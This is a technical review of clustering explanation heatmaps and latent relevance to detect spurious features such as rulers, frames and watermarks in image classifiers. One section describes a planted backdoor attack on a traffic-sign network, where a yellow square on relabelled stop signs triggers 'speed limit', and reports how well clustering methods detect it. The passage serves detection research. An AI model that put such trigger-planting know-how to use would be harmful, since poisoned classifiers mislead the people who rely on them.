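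The group tested this remedy at length in *Targeted Data Augmentation for Improving Model Robustness* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski, 2025). The paper mentions GEBI as one possible aid for finding artefacts, but the group labelled 2,000 photographs by hand and added existing labels for about 2,000 more. Frames appeared in 26% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones, which explains why a network would learn to associate them with cancer. Rulers appeared in 29% of the malignant images and 21% of the benign ones.

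The study repeated the insertion test with three networks and five frames. The last column of the table gives the result after training with random frames, at the best of four insertion rates.

| Network | Predictions changed by a ruler | Predictions changed by a frame | Changed by a frame after the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.9% | 25.6% | 0.7% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
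| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 66.6% | 1.2% |

At least 95% of the changes caused by frames were from benign to malignant. The result for DenseNet121 is close to the 2020 figure of 22%, so the earlier finding did not depend on one particular frame. All three networks had learned from the same photographs, yet their results differed, which is a good reason to test each classifier separately.

The suspicion about rulers also had some basis. Rulers changed few predictions, but most of those changes were from malignant to benign, which in practice would mean missed cancers. This is surprising because rulers were slightly more common in the malignant images of the labelled sample, so counting artefacts does not reliably predict how a network will use them.

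Buler, Buler and colleagues, including Grochowski, continued labelling on a larger scale in *A Holistic Approach to Multi-Modal Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026), releasing 57,630 yes-or-no labels for artefacts such as hair, rulers and fluids in another widely used skin collection. With labels like these, one could count the artefacts in each of GEBI's clusters instead of judging them by eye.

Other researchers have continued to cluster heatmaps without the images. In *ExMap*, Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024) applied spectral clustering to LRP heatmaps and used the groups to retrain the classifier. They then measured its accuracy on the group where it did worst, such as birds photographed against an atypical background. On all five datasets, this accuracy was higher than when they grouped images by the activations in the network's second-to-last layer. Their results show that heatmap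 clusters can be useful on their own, although groups that are useful for retraining may not be easy for a person to interpret. They did not try clustering heatmaps and photographs together. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) also recommends clustering heatmaps to find suspicious medical images, provided that a person then decides whether an unusual cluster reflects a confounder.

### How much should the photograph count?

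Joining two vectors adds their squared distances. If the photograph has weight $c$ and the heatmap has weight 1, the squared distance between two cases is

$$c\,\|x - y\|^2 + \|r - s\|^2$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the photographs and $r$ and $s$ their heatmaps. GEBI does not set $c$ explicitly, but some value is always implied by the scale of the numbers.

The four small images from earlier show what the weight does. Two have a light background and two have a dark one. Each has a grey tag at position A or B, and the classifier relies only on this tag.

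| Pair of images | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same background, tags in different positions | 2.2 or 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Different backgrounds, tags in the same position | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Different backgrounds, tags in different positions | 9.1 | 2.7 |

With $c = 1$, each image is closest to the one with the same background, so clustering separates light from dark. With $c = 0.1$, each image is closest to the one with the tag in the same position, so clustering separates A from B. The clustering switches at about $c = 0.28$. The classifier is the same throughout, but an analyst who saw only one of these results could easily mistake it for the classifier's behaviour.

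One remedy is to rescale both parts so that they contribute equally to the average squared distance. In this example, that gives $c = 0.27$, almost exactly where the grouping switches from one split to the other. The images vary as much in background as in position, so equal weighting doesn't clearly favor either split.

GEBI describes each photograph with 10 numbers and each heatmap with 20. Their weight in the clustering also depends on how much those numbers vary. If all 30 varied equally, the heatmap would count twice as much as the photograph. But Isomap's numbers keep the scale of the original distances, and the published steps don't include rescaling them. If photographs were typically ten times as far apart as heatmaps, each photograph number would contribute about a hundred times as much as each heatmap number, and the photograph would outweigh the heatmap by about 50 to 1. Mikołajczyk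 and colleagues report the best results with about half as many numbers for photographs as for heatmaps, though this depends on what they counted as best.

Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch's code page, *Global Explanations for Bias Identification*, includes ready-made heatmaps, so anyone could rerun the clustering with different weights. Groups that appear across a wide range of weights would deserve more trust than groups that appear at only one.

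### Masking and cropping

No weight solves the ruler problem. GEBI uses numbers that describe the whole photograph, and it doesn't link the hot spot to the pixels beneath it. In the earlier example of a grey tag and a black dot in the same cell, the heatmaps are identical and the squared distance between the photographs is 0.25. For two photographs with the same tag in the same cell but different backgrounds, the squared distance is 7.35. The ratio is about 29 to 1 whatever $c$ is, so the tag is always closer to the dot than to another tag on a different background. The same problem would arise with a ruler and an unusual structure on similar skin.

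The alternative is to use the heatmap to select part of the photograph. Masking keeps the pixels in the hot region and sets the rest to a fixed value, here 0. Cropping keeps only the hot region and also discards its position in the photograph. The table gives the squared distances for the small images.

| Pair of images | Joined, weight $c$ | Masked | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tag and position, different backgrounds | $7.35c$ | 0 | 0 |
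| Tag and black dot, same position and background | $0.25c$ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Same tag and background, different positions | $0.32c + 2$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Masking removes the background, but a tag that has moved still counts as a different feature. Cropping solves both problems. In skin photographs, masking with black would also make a black frame under the hot spot look the same as the masked pixels. A mid-grey fill would avoid this.

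Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, clustered image segments to compare two classifiers. They cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid, scored the segments by their effect on the prediction, and kept the five highest-scoring. A third network, trained on everyday photographs, turned each segment into a vector, and k-means grouped the vectors.

In Schoop and colleagues' main test, both classifiers learned to recognise five kinds of flower, but half of the second classifier's sunflower training pictures had a watermark at a random position. When they added watermarks to half of the test images of every kind of flower, the first classifier got 95.1% right and the second 79.6%. One of the three clusters consisted almost entirely of watermarks, regardless of their position in the picture. The watermarks' scores were close to zero for the first classifier and high for the second.

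In this situation, clustering heatmaps by location splits one strategy into many groups. Cropping also makes the weight unnecessary, because the heatmap selects and scores the segments while the third network determines which ones look alike. The clusters therefore depend heavily on the third network. When Schoop and colleagues replaced one classifier with an untrained network, similar segments still formed clusters, and only the near-zero scores showed that the untrained network wasn't using them. A network trained on everyday photographs may also miss differences between skin structures that matter to a dermatologist.

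*Salient ImageNet* (2021) used heatmaps as masks for testing classifiers instead of clustering them. Each heatmap shows where in an image a single unit inside a network responds. People looked at five images for each unit and decided whether the unit responded to the object itself or to something that accompanied it. The study produced masks for 52,521 images, and researchers can corrupt the masked regions to measure how much any classifier's accuracy depends on them.

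A crop shows what is under the hot spot, but it may not show which property of that region matters. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), three attribution methods highlighted the nose for both a big-nose classifier and a pointy-nose classifier, so crops would have looked the same. Editing the faces until the predictions changed revealed a difference, because the two classifiers' outputs tended to move in opposite directions.

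Cropping also fails when position is the only clue. In the aeroplane photographs, for example, cropped patches of the blue padding would be indistinguishable from patches of sky. Schoop and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards location and context, and suggest summarising separately where in the images the highest-scoring segments lie.

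## Removing position: relevance inside the network, Fourier transforms and alignment

Cropping a photograph to its hot spot discards position, but it requires a second network to measure how similar the crops are. The classifier already contains detectors for edges, textures and parts of objects, which respond to a feature in much the same way wherever it appears. One can therefore cluster the relevance of these units inside the network, called latent relevance, instead of the relevance of pixels.

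### One number per learned feature

A convolutional layer consists of channels. Each channel applies one learned filter at every location, so it produces a grid of activations that are high wherever its feature appears. To compute latent relevance, LRP starts from the output score as usual but stops at the chosen layer, where channel $c$ has relevance $R_c(u)$ at location $u$. Adding up each channel over all locations leaves one number per channel:

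$$R_c = \sum_u R_c(u)$$

Each image then becomes a vector with one entry per channel in the layer, for example 512 in the last convolutional layers of VGG-16. Because of the conservation rule, the entries still add up to roughly the classifier's score. The vector divides this score among features instead of the image locations used in a pixel heatmap.

Suppose that a feature moves by $s$ and its relevance in every channel moves with it, so that the new relevance at $u$ is $R_c(u-s)$. Then

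$$\sum_u R_c(u-s) = \sum_u R_c(u) = R_c$$

because both sums contain the same numbers in a different order. The squared distance between the two vectors is zero, however far the feature has moved.

In the small images from earlier, suppose the network has one channel for grey tags and one for black dots. Summing each channel over all positions gives (1, 0) for a tag at either A or B and (0, 1) for a dot at A, which avoids both splitting and merging. Stopping at an inner layer without summing avoids only merging, because the two channels then have 32 values between them and tags at A and B are still a squared distance of 2 apart. Deeper layers usually have coarser grids, so hot spots there overlap more often, but only the sum removes location completely.

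### Where a shift still changes the vector

In real networks, moving a feature can change its relevance as well as shift it. At the border, part of the feature may lie outside the frame, and missing pixels are usually replaced with zeros. A tag that touches the edge can therefore activate different channels from the same tag further in.

Pooling between layers causes small differences everywhere in the image. For example, suppose a layer keeps the larger value of each pair in a row of four activations. If a tag activates the first two positions, the result is 1 and 0. If the tag moves one step to the right, it straddles both pairs and the result is 1 and 1. Its total activation has doubled, and its relevance may change too.

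Some networks also learn separate weights for each location. VGG-16 does so after its last convolutional layer. If $a_c(u)$ is the activation of channel $c$ at location $u$ and $v_c(u)$ its weight in a simple weighted sum, the channel's relevance is

$$R_c = \sum_u v_c(u)\,a_c(u)$$

If the same tag has a weight of 2 at A and 0.5 at B, its relevance is 2 at A but only 0.5 at B. The classifier does give the tag more weight at A, but an analyst might not want two groups because of that. Scaling the vectors to length 1 makes them identical only if no other channel is relevant.

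Different features can again be merged if one channel responds to several of them. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) grouped channels of VGG-16 that respond to similar images. One group responded to keyboard keys, round buttons and rectangular roof shingles. If a single channel responded to all three, a classifier that relied on keys in one photograph and shingles in another could produce the same vector for both. The paper also found that channels with similar activations can differ in relevance, for instance between a remote control and a laptop. A vector with many channels may therefore separate features that no single channel can.

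As in pooled heatmaps, positive and negative relevance can also cancel when a channel is summed.

### SpRAy on the thousand classes of ImageNet

SpRAy was first applied to 20 classes, few enough for a person to compare the eigenvalues of each. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) extended it to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and also tried it on relevance inside the network, using VGG-16 and LRP.

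The main tool of Anders and colleagues is the spectral embedding, the new coordinates that the eigenvectors give each heatmap. The original method used these coordinates only to assign clusters. Anders and colleagues also drew their scatter plots from them, so the plots match the clusters more closely but are even weaker as independent confirmation of the clusters.

To rank the classes, they measured how cleanly the clusters separate in the embedding. With $\mu_k$ for the centre of cluster $k$ and $\mu$ for the centre of all the points, the scatter between and within clusters is

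$$S^{(b)} = \sum_k (\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top, \qquad S^{(w)} = \sum_k \sum_{x \in k} (x-\mu_k)(x-\mu_k)^\top$$

Fisher discriminant analysis finds directions in which the separation between groups is large compared with the spread within them. The separability score $\tau$ of a class is the average result of this analysis over several clusterings, for example with different numbers of clusters.

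The four linked items from the explanation of spectral clustering illustrate this score. With a weak link in the middle, the second eigenvector gives them the values 1, 0.91, −0.91 and −1, and the ratio of the two scatters is about 220. If all the links are equally strong, the values become 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and the ratio falls to 4.5. A computer can calculate this ratio for a thousand classes, and a person can then start with the classes that score highest.

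Anders and colleagues first tested the score on handwritten digits. For each digit, they coloured 20% of its training images and trained a separate network. Six networks had high scores, and five of these got fewer than 30% of the test images right when every image had that colour, so they had clearly learned the shortcut. The network for the digit 8 also tended to mistake coloured digits for an 8, yet its score was close to zero. Colour, as a confounder, has no position of its own, since it covers the same pixels as the digit. The heatmaps could reveal it only because the researchers kept separate relevance values for red, green and blue instead of adding them up.

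On ImageNet, Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged whether each contained a likely confounder. The score ranked the classes well within the top 20, but did little better than chance among the random classes and the bottom 20, which they attribute to the small number of confounders in these groups. They call a high score an excellent indicator, but the random classes, where the ranking hardly helped, cover the whole range of scores. The score therefore seems useful for finding a few striking cases, but a low score doesn't show that a class is free of confounders.

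Clusters in the pixel heatmaps led to several suspicious features:

- watermarks on photographs of garbage trucks
- the heads of shop mannequins wearing stoles
- two watermarks on photographs of cartons, one in Chinese characters across the centre and one in Latin letters at the bottom right
- laptop lids, all rendered by computer from the same angle on a white background

A feature could receive relevance without having much effect. When Anders and colleagues added the garbage-truck watermark to every test image, the accuracy of their networks fell only slightly. Adding the Chinese characters reduced accuracy more, and adding a jigsaw pattern made it collapse. But the jigsaw pattern is often the only thing that defines the class "jigsaw puzzle", so it is reasonable for the network to use it.

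### Which layer separates a confounder best

Anders and colleagues then repeated the clustering with relevance from inner layers, using between 2 and 32 clusters, and compared the scores at the input with those at layers 2 to 10. They do not describe summing each channel's relevance over locations, so their results show the effect of depth but may not show the effect of removing position.

| Class | Layer with the highest score | Likely confounder |
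|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Input | Lids seen from the same angle |
| Mountain bike | Input | Grey border with a watermark |
| Swimming trunks | Layer 4 | Bare male upper bodies |

They measured each cluster's importance by leaving it out and recording how far the score fell. For swimming trunks, the two most important clusters contained good examples of the class and the cluster of upper bodies came third, so an analyst who opened only the top cluster would have missed it.

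The lids and the border occupy nearly the same pixels in each affected image, while upper bodies vary in position and pose. Anders and colleagues conclude that more complex confounders separate best in deeper layers. Three classes are weak evidence for a general rule, but their later experiments also support it.

In one experiment, researchers trained VGG-16 on skin photographs in which coloured plasters appear only beside harmless moles. They then trained a linear classifier to separate activations of photographs with and without plasters, and used the direction perpendicular to its boundary to represent the plasters. Adding this direction at layer 10 raised the average probability of "harmless mole" from 0.51 to 0.94, whereas adding the corresponding direction at the input lowered it to 0.00. Heatmaps for the direction marked the plasters precisely at layer 10, but at layer 4 they were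 blurry and partly covered the mole. This shows that the deeper layer represents the plasters in a more usable form, but not that clustering would have found them, since the researchers already knew about them.

Delzer and Bender give another reason to use deeper layers. Two features that cover the same pixels, such as a background texture and a colour cast, can't be separated using pixel heatmaps. They can be separated using latent relevance if the network handles them in different channels. Later tests against known labels, in 2026, measured how much the choice of layer matters.

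### Clustering concept relevance vectors

Later work usually calls the channels "concepts" and the summed channels a concept relevance vector, but a channel need not correspond to anything a person would name.

*Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* (2023) introduced prototypical concept-based explanations, or PCX. For the training images of each class, it computes concept relevance vectors $\nu$ and models their distribution as a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

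$$p(\nu) = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread in each direction. Each cloud represents a strategy, and its centre is a prototype. For example, flamingos photographed from different distances may form separate clouds. Unlike spectral clustering, this model assumes roughly elliptical groups, but it also gives every new image a probability. A very low probability can indicate an unusual decision.

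The paper prefers relevance to activations because a channel can be active without affecting the decision. In its scatter plots, the groups were more clearly separated for relevance than for activations, though such plots are weak evidence.

*Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the method to networks that outline or locate objects in images. It sums each channel's relevance over all locations, fits the mixture to the training images, and compares each new prediction with the nearest prototype to label it as ordinary or an outlier. Discarding location suits this kind of task because the objects can be anywhere in the frame.

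*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) plots the images of a class according to how important each concept was for the decision. Images close together in the plot rely on similar concepts, even if the network's overall descriptions of them differ. In one example, the plot helps to explain why a network mistook other images for lemons by showing which strategy it had applied to them. The work also records how often each concept is the most important and how reliably it leads to a correct answer. A concept that is often the most important but is unreliable is an obvious place to look for a confounder, although a Clever Hans strategy may look reliable if the test images share the confounder.

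### Prototype heatmaps of traffic signs

In *This looks more like that*, Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021) compared SpRAy with other clustering methods on images in which they had planted a confounder. They used ProtoPNet, a network that learns ten prototypes for each class. A prototype is a vector that represents a small part of a training image. The network compares each prototype with every location in a new image, keeps the highest similarity for that prototype, and bases its decision on these similarities.

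Gautam and colleagues wanted to see what each prototype responds to, so they used LRP to pass each of an image's ten prototype similarities back to the pixels. This gave ten heatmaps per image, which kept location. The similarities alone would have made a short vector without locations, much like summed channels.

The images were American traffic signs in five classes. In three versions of the training set, the researchers placed a yellow square, like a sticky note, at the bottom of 100%, 50% or 20% of the stop signs. In a fourth, they put it on 15% of the stop signs and labelled these as speed limits, which is known as a backdoor attack.

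When every stop sign in the training data had a square on it, the network recognised every test stop sign with a square but only 6.5% of those without. Two prototypes seemed responsible, and removing them reduced the accuracy on signs with squares to 21.6%. But retraining only the last layer, which weights the prototypes, raised it to 88.8%, so the remaining prototypes must also have contained information about the square. Since a confounder can be spread over many internal units, an analyst shouldn't expect to find it in just one.

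The researchers then tested how well each clustering method could divide the images into two groups, with and without the square. The table gives the accuracy of this division and its F1 score, which combines the share of images in the chosen group that have the square with the share of all images with the square that are in that group. The highest possible F1 score is 1.

| Method | Square on 50% | Square on 20% | Backdoor |
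|---|---|---|---|
| SpRAy, one LRP heatmap per image | 64.66%, F1 0.45 | 72.91%, F1 0.04 | 97.61%, F1 0.91 |
| SpRAy, ten prototype heatmaps joined | 53.59%, F1 0.68 | 76.29%, F1 0.08 | 80.23%, F1 0.02 |
| Co-Reg, multi-view spectral clustering | 99.57%, F1 0.99 | 94.54%, F1 0.86 | 99.42%, F1 0.98 |
| SiMVC, multi-view neural network | 99.43%, F1 0.99 | 97.99%, F1 0.95 | 79.44%, F1 0.60 |
| MCGC, multi-view graph clustering | 67.53%, F1 0.72 | 80.03%, F1 0.61 | 91.60%, F1 0.76 |

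The paper's text gives 59.12% instead of 53.59% for joined prototype heatmaps in the 50% setting. Either figure is poor when half of the images have the square. The F1 score of 0.68 is also poor, since putting every image into one group would give 0.67. In the 20% setting, calling every image clean would be right 80% of the time, which is better than both versions of SpRAy.

Multi-view clustering treats the ten heatmaps as ten views of one image. Co-Reg, for example, groups the images in each view separately but pushes the groupings to agree. Gautam and colleagues think SpRAy failed because it does not capture the dependencies between views. That fits the success of Co-Reg, but MCGC also combined the views and did only moderately well in the 50% setting. SpRAy also succeeded on the backdoor with a single heatmap per image. The researchers attribute this exception to the heatmaps containing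 negative relevance from the stop sign as well as positive relevance for the speed limit, which made the altered images stand out.

Position does not explain SpRAy's failure here, because the square was always at the bottom of the sign and the multi-view methods succeeded with pixel heatmaps that still contained location. The square also affected the network's decisions less than one might expect. Although the network was trained with squares on half of the stop signs, it still recognised 94.6% of stop signs without a square.

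### Fourier magnitudes

One can also remove position without looking inside the network, by clustering Fourier transforms of the heatmaps. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. For a heatmap $r$ on an $n$ by $n$ grid, the coefficient of the wave with frequency $k$ is

$$\hat r(k) = \sum_u r(u)\, e^{-2\pi i\, k\cdot u/n}$$

This is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of the wave and its phase gives the position of the crests. Moving the whole heatmap by $s$, with anything that leaves one side returning on the other, changes the coefficient to

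$$\hat r_s(k) = e^{-2\pi i\, k\cdot s/n}\;\hat r(k)$$

The extra factor has magnitude 1, so it changes only the phase. If one keeps only the magnitudes, the original and shifted heatmaps are identical.

For a heatmap with a single hot pixel at A, the sum has only one term and the magnitude is 1 at every frequency. A hot pixel at B gives the same magnitudes, so all the tags in the 4 by 4 images end up in one group. But so does a black dot, an eye or any other feature with a single hot pixel. The magnitudes therefore prevent splitting but make merging worse, because pixel distances could at least separate different features in different places.

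Fourier magnitudes preserve the shape of a hot spot. On the 4 by 4 grid, the squared distance between the magnitudes of a horizontal pair of hot pixels and those of a vertical pair is about 1.1, on the same scale as the pixel distances. However, rotating a heatmap by 180 degrees doesn't change its magnitudes.

The method also does not prevent splitting when only part of the heatmap moves. Suppose a classifier relies on a horse, which stays in one cell, and a tag, which is one cell to the horse's right in one image and two cells to its right in another. The squared distance between the two heatmaps is 2. The squared distance between their Fourier magnitudes is also 2, because the magnitudes depend on the gap between the two hot spots. Photographs in which a confounder moves relative to a legitimate feature would have the same problem, and these are the images for which an analyst would most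 want the method to work.

*Kernel Spectral Clustering* (2016) notes that the magnitudes of high frequencies are unstable when an image deforms slightly, and points to wavelet scattering as a remedy. Wavelet scattering replaces the endless waves of the Fourier transform with short local ones, and repeatedly takes magnitudes and averages.

Skin photographs have no natural "up", so one might also want to ignore rotation. *Consistent and scalable detection and comparison of spatial patterns* (2026) does this for maps of gene activity in tissue. It discards the phases and averages the strength of the waves over all directions, which leaves a short list of values from coarse to fine patterns. For heatmaps, such a list would show how large and how scattered the hot spots are, but very little about what they cover.

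A method with a similar name, DFT-LRP, measures something else. As *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) explains, it starts from pixel relevance of the form $R_i = x_i c_i$, where $c_i$ is the classifier's sensitivity to pixel $i$, and redistributes the total among waves $u_j$:

$$\sum_i x_i c_i = \sum_j (u_j^\top x)(u_j^\top c)$$

Each wave's relevance depends on how strongly the photograph contains it and how sensitive the classifier is to it. If the sensitivity moves with the image, a circular shift changes the phases of the image and the sensitivity equally, so the total relevance at each frequency stays the same. Unlike the Fourier magnitudes of a heatmap, a vector of these totals could distinguish fine print from smooth sky even when the hot spots over them have the same shape.

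### Alignment, blurring and transport distances

Registration makes position comparable across images instead of discarding it. Tinauer and colleagues used it to align brain heatmaps to a template. They first matched each iron map to a structural scan of the same person, then fitted it to the template with a more flexible deformation.

Registration can itself affect the clusters. For the network whose groups matched the diagnosis after warping, Tinauer and colleagues suspect that one group, which mixed patients and healthy people, may partly reflect the deformation. Skin photographs have no template to register to. Centring every heatmap on the lesion would remove some of the variation in position, but a ruler or plaster could still lie on any side of the lesion.

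Blurring is a more modest remedy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes blurring and standardising heatmaps before SpRAy so that small shifts matter less. If blurring turns two hot spots into Gaussian spots of width $b$ that lie a distance $d$ apart, and each heatmap has length 1, their squared distance is

$$2\left(1 - e^{-d^2/4b^2}\right)$$

This is 0.44 when the shift equals the width of the blur and 1.96, almost the maximum of 2, when the shift is four times as large. Blurring therefore makes up for slight misalignment but not for a tag in the opposite corner.

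Optimal transport also takes account of how far a hot spot has moved. It treats one heatmap as a pile of sand and asks how much work it takes to rearrange it into the other. If $\pi(u,v)$ is the amount that moves from $u$ to $v$, the squared distance is

$$W_2^2 = \min_\pi \sum_{u,v} \pi(u,v)\,\|u-v\|^2$$

where the plan $\pi$ has to turn the first heatmap exactly into the second. For two single hot pixels, $W_2$ is simply the distance between them.

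*Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) applies this distance to heatmaps of weather forecasts. The heatmaps it combines show similar patterns in slightly different places, so an ordinary average would blur them. The paper instead uses the map with the smallest total squared transport distance to all of them. Because this distance requires non-negative values, the method first takes absolute values and scales each map to a total of 1, which discards the sign of the relevance and the strength of the decision.

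The paper averages heatmaps and does not cluster them. If they were clustered using a transport distance, hot spots in neighbouring cells would count as close, so tags spread evenly over an image could form a chain and end up in one group. But any other feature with a similar hot spot in the same region would join the chain too. Two tags in opposite corners, with none in between, would be further apart than any other pair.

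The table compares these options for single features with relevance 1. A and B are three cells apart in the same row, and the inner layer has a separate channel for each feature.

| Squared distance between | Same feature, at A and B | Different features, both at A | Different features, at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel heatmaps | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Pixel heatmaps, by optimal transport | 9 | 0 | 9 |
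| Fourier magnitudes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inner layer, locations kept | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inner layer, channels summed | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Only summed channels give a distance of zero for the same feature and a positive distance for different features. This result depends on the assumption that different features use separate channels, which is only partly true of real networks.

### What gets lost without position

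Removing position can hide a confounder that is recognisable only by its position. The padding strips in the aeroplane photographs looked just like sky. If a network has a channel for plain blue areas, relevance on the strips and on the sky is added to the same sum, so clustering can't separate the two strategies.

Anders and colleagues found a related loss in deeper layers. They tried to make the network ignore the rounded corners of some photographs of stoles. The correction worked at layer 4, but at layer 10 it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased. Every photograph with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the method could not separate the corners from the stole using the examples alone, and the deeper layer apparently represented the stole better.

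One compromise would be to sum each channel over a few broad zones, such as the border and the centre, instead of the whole image. This would separate the strips from most of the sky, but a confounder whose zone varied from image to image would again be split across clusters.

Latent clusters are also harder to read. An average pixel heatmap shows at a glance that a cluster has relevance in the bottom left corner. The average of a latent cluster may be a list of 512 numbers, one for each unnamed channel. To interpret it, a person has to find the channels with the most relevance and look at images that activate them strongly. Those images may show both keyboards and roofs.

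Concept relevance propagation makes this easier. As Delzer and Bender explain, it passes relevance back to the pixels only through chosen channels, so an analyst can get a separate heatmap for each important channel in a cluster. These heatmaps restore information about position after clustering. For a channel that responds to plain blue, they would show whether its relevance came from the sky or from the strips at the border.

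## Tests against known labels, and how to check a cluster

Separate heatmaps for the important channels help a person interpret a cluster, but they don't show how many of its images belong elsewhere. Measuring that requires images with known confounders. Delzer and Bender ran such a test in 2026 to find out whether SpRAy could identify which training images contain a confounder. Several methods for making a classifier less dependent on a confounder need those labels.

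### Five datasets with a known confounder

Each of their datasets has two classes and one confounder.

| Dataset | Classes | Confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not smiling | Opacity of a watermark at the bottom right |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue with or without breast cancer metastases | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
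| Follicles | Ovarian follicles at an early or a later stage | Size of the follicle |

For the first four, Delzer and Bender put together sets of 1,000 images in two versions. In the symmetric version, one class had 490 images without the confounder and 10 with it, and the other class had 10 without it and 490 with it. (For gender or background brightness, "having" the confounder means having one of two values.) In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly split and the other had 490 images without the confounder and 10 with it. There were too few follicle images to select from in this way, so that dataset kept its natural, less extreme imbalance.

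They trained a separate ResNet-18 on each set and measured its accuracy for all four combinations of class and confounder. On symmetric Squares, the average was 51.1% and the worst combination reached only 1.8%, so the network relied almost entirely on the background. On symmetric CelebA Blond, the average was 72.7% and the worst was 38.2%, so gender apparently influenced that network much less than the background influenced the Squares network. This affects how to read the scores, which measure whether the clusters match the presence of the confounder. If a network uses gender only some of the time, there is no reason to expect its heatmaps to split neatly into men and women.

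### How many images landed in the right group

Delzer and Bender clustered relevance from a chosen layer of each network, one class at a time. For every group, they report the percentage of images that truly belonged there. The table converts these percentages into counts for the smaller groups. Where a cell has two numbers, each is for one of the two classes.

| Dataset | True size of the small group | Images SpRAy put in it | Correct among these |
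|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable groups | – |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | 10 per affected class | No usable groups | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 10 and 10 | No usable group, and 11 | – and 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
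| Follicles | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

The groups on Squares matched the known labels almost perfectly. On the tissue slides, SpRAy found most of the ten exceptions in two cases but failed completely in a third case. In the evenly split class of the asymmetric version, only about 67% of the labels were right, compared with 50% for guessing. The follicle results are respectable, but they deserve some caution because the group sizes reported with them don't match the dataset description.

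The lowest score, 20%, comes from the watermark. SpRAy put 30 non-smiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, and only 6 of them had one. These assignments are poor labels, but they are more useful to a person looking for something suspicious. Only ten images in the class (2%) had a bold watermark, and someone who opened the 30 images in the group would see six of them.

The poor labels also made corrections to the network less effective. One method, which penalises sensitivity to the confounder during further training, raised the average accuracy from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's. Another, which removes the confounder's direction from the activations, reached 65.9% with the true labels and 64.6% with SpRAy's. Accuracy fell more with the first method partly because it involved choosing among many trained versions using a handful of wrongly labelled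 images.

Delzer and Bender had expected better results with a watermark, given the success with the copyright tag in 2019. Their watermark was always in the same corner, so position can't explain the difference. But every face had a watermark, which varied only in opacity, on a continuous scale, and could blend into the background. The tag was either present or absent, and it was far more common.

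The Squares result doesn't show that SpRAy can cope with features that move. The squares sit at random positions, but the network relied on the background, which fills nearly the whole image wherever the square is. Testing this would require swapping the roles, so that the background defines the class and the square is the confounder. Delzer and Bender also didn't cluster the raw images. Pixel distances on Squares would depend mainly on background brightness too, so SpRAy's best result comes from the dataset where heatmaps have the least obvious advantage over raw images.

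### Clusters of background colour and black bars

Some clusters were unrelated to the intended confounder. In the hair-colour task, plots of the spectral embedding often showed faces grouped by background colour instead of gender. In the tissue slides, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and these stood out more than the images with an unusual colour cast.

This complicates the contrast in which photographs group by colour and heatmaps by location, but it may not be a failure. All the images with a black bar belonged to the healthy class, so the network could have learned to use the bar. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour was also correlated with hair colour in their selection of faces. Such chance correlations are likely with only 1,000 images. If the network did use these features, SpRAy found real strategies that nobody had labelled,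 and the score counted them as errors.

Clusters alone can't show whether a feature affects the decision, because a feature can change the relevance without changing the decision. In ResNet-18, for example, the penultimate layer holds one number for each of 512 channels, averaged over the image, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. With basic LRP, distances between relevance vectors at this layer therefore follow the same formula as for a linear classifier, with channels in place of pixels. The formula squares every difference, so changes that cancel out in the score still add to the distance.

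Suppose a black bar adds 3 to the relevance of one channel and subtracts 3 from another. The score stays the same, but the squared distance to an otherwise identical image is 18. A group of images with black bars could form a tight cluster in this layer even if the bars didn't affect any prediction.

Delzer and Bender had no labels for either feature and left the question open. Counting the background colours in each class would show whether colour could help the network tell the classes apart. Finding out whether the network learned to use colour would require recolouring the backgrounds and running it again.

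### Layers, settings and clusters drawn by hand

The choice of layer affected the results more than any other setting. For one class of symmetric Squares, relevance from layer 6 formed two separate groups, one with bright backgrounds and one with dark. At layer 12, the penultimate layer, the larger group split up and matched the background less well. For the watermark, the tissue slides and the follicles, the last two layers before the output usually gave the best results.

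This agrees with what Anders and colleagues found earlier, that more complex confounders separate best in deeper layers. It is also a reason not to assume that removing position always helps. Layer 6 gave cleaner groups than layer 12, even though layer 6 still has an 8 by 8 grid of locations for images of this size and layer 12 has none. Since the two layers differ in both depth and location information, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the difference.

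Delzer and Bender tried k-means and three other automatic clustering algorithms on the spectral embedding, and only DBSCAN produced usable labels, and then only occasionally. DBSCAN grows a cluster from any point that has enough neighbours within a set distance and treats isolated points as noise. The other algorithms probably failed because the groups differed so much in size. K-means often does better by its own criterion if it splits a spread-out group of 490 images in half than if it gives a group of ten its own centre.

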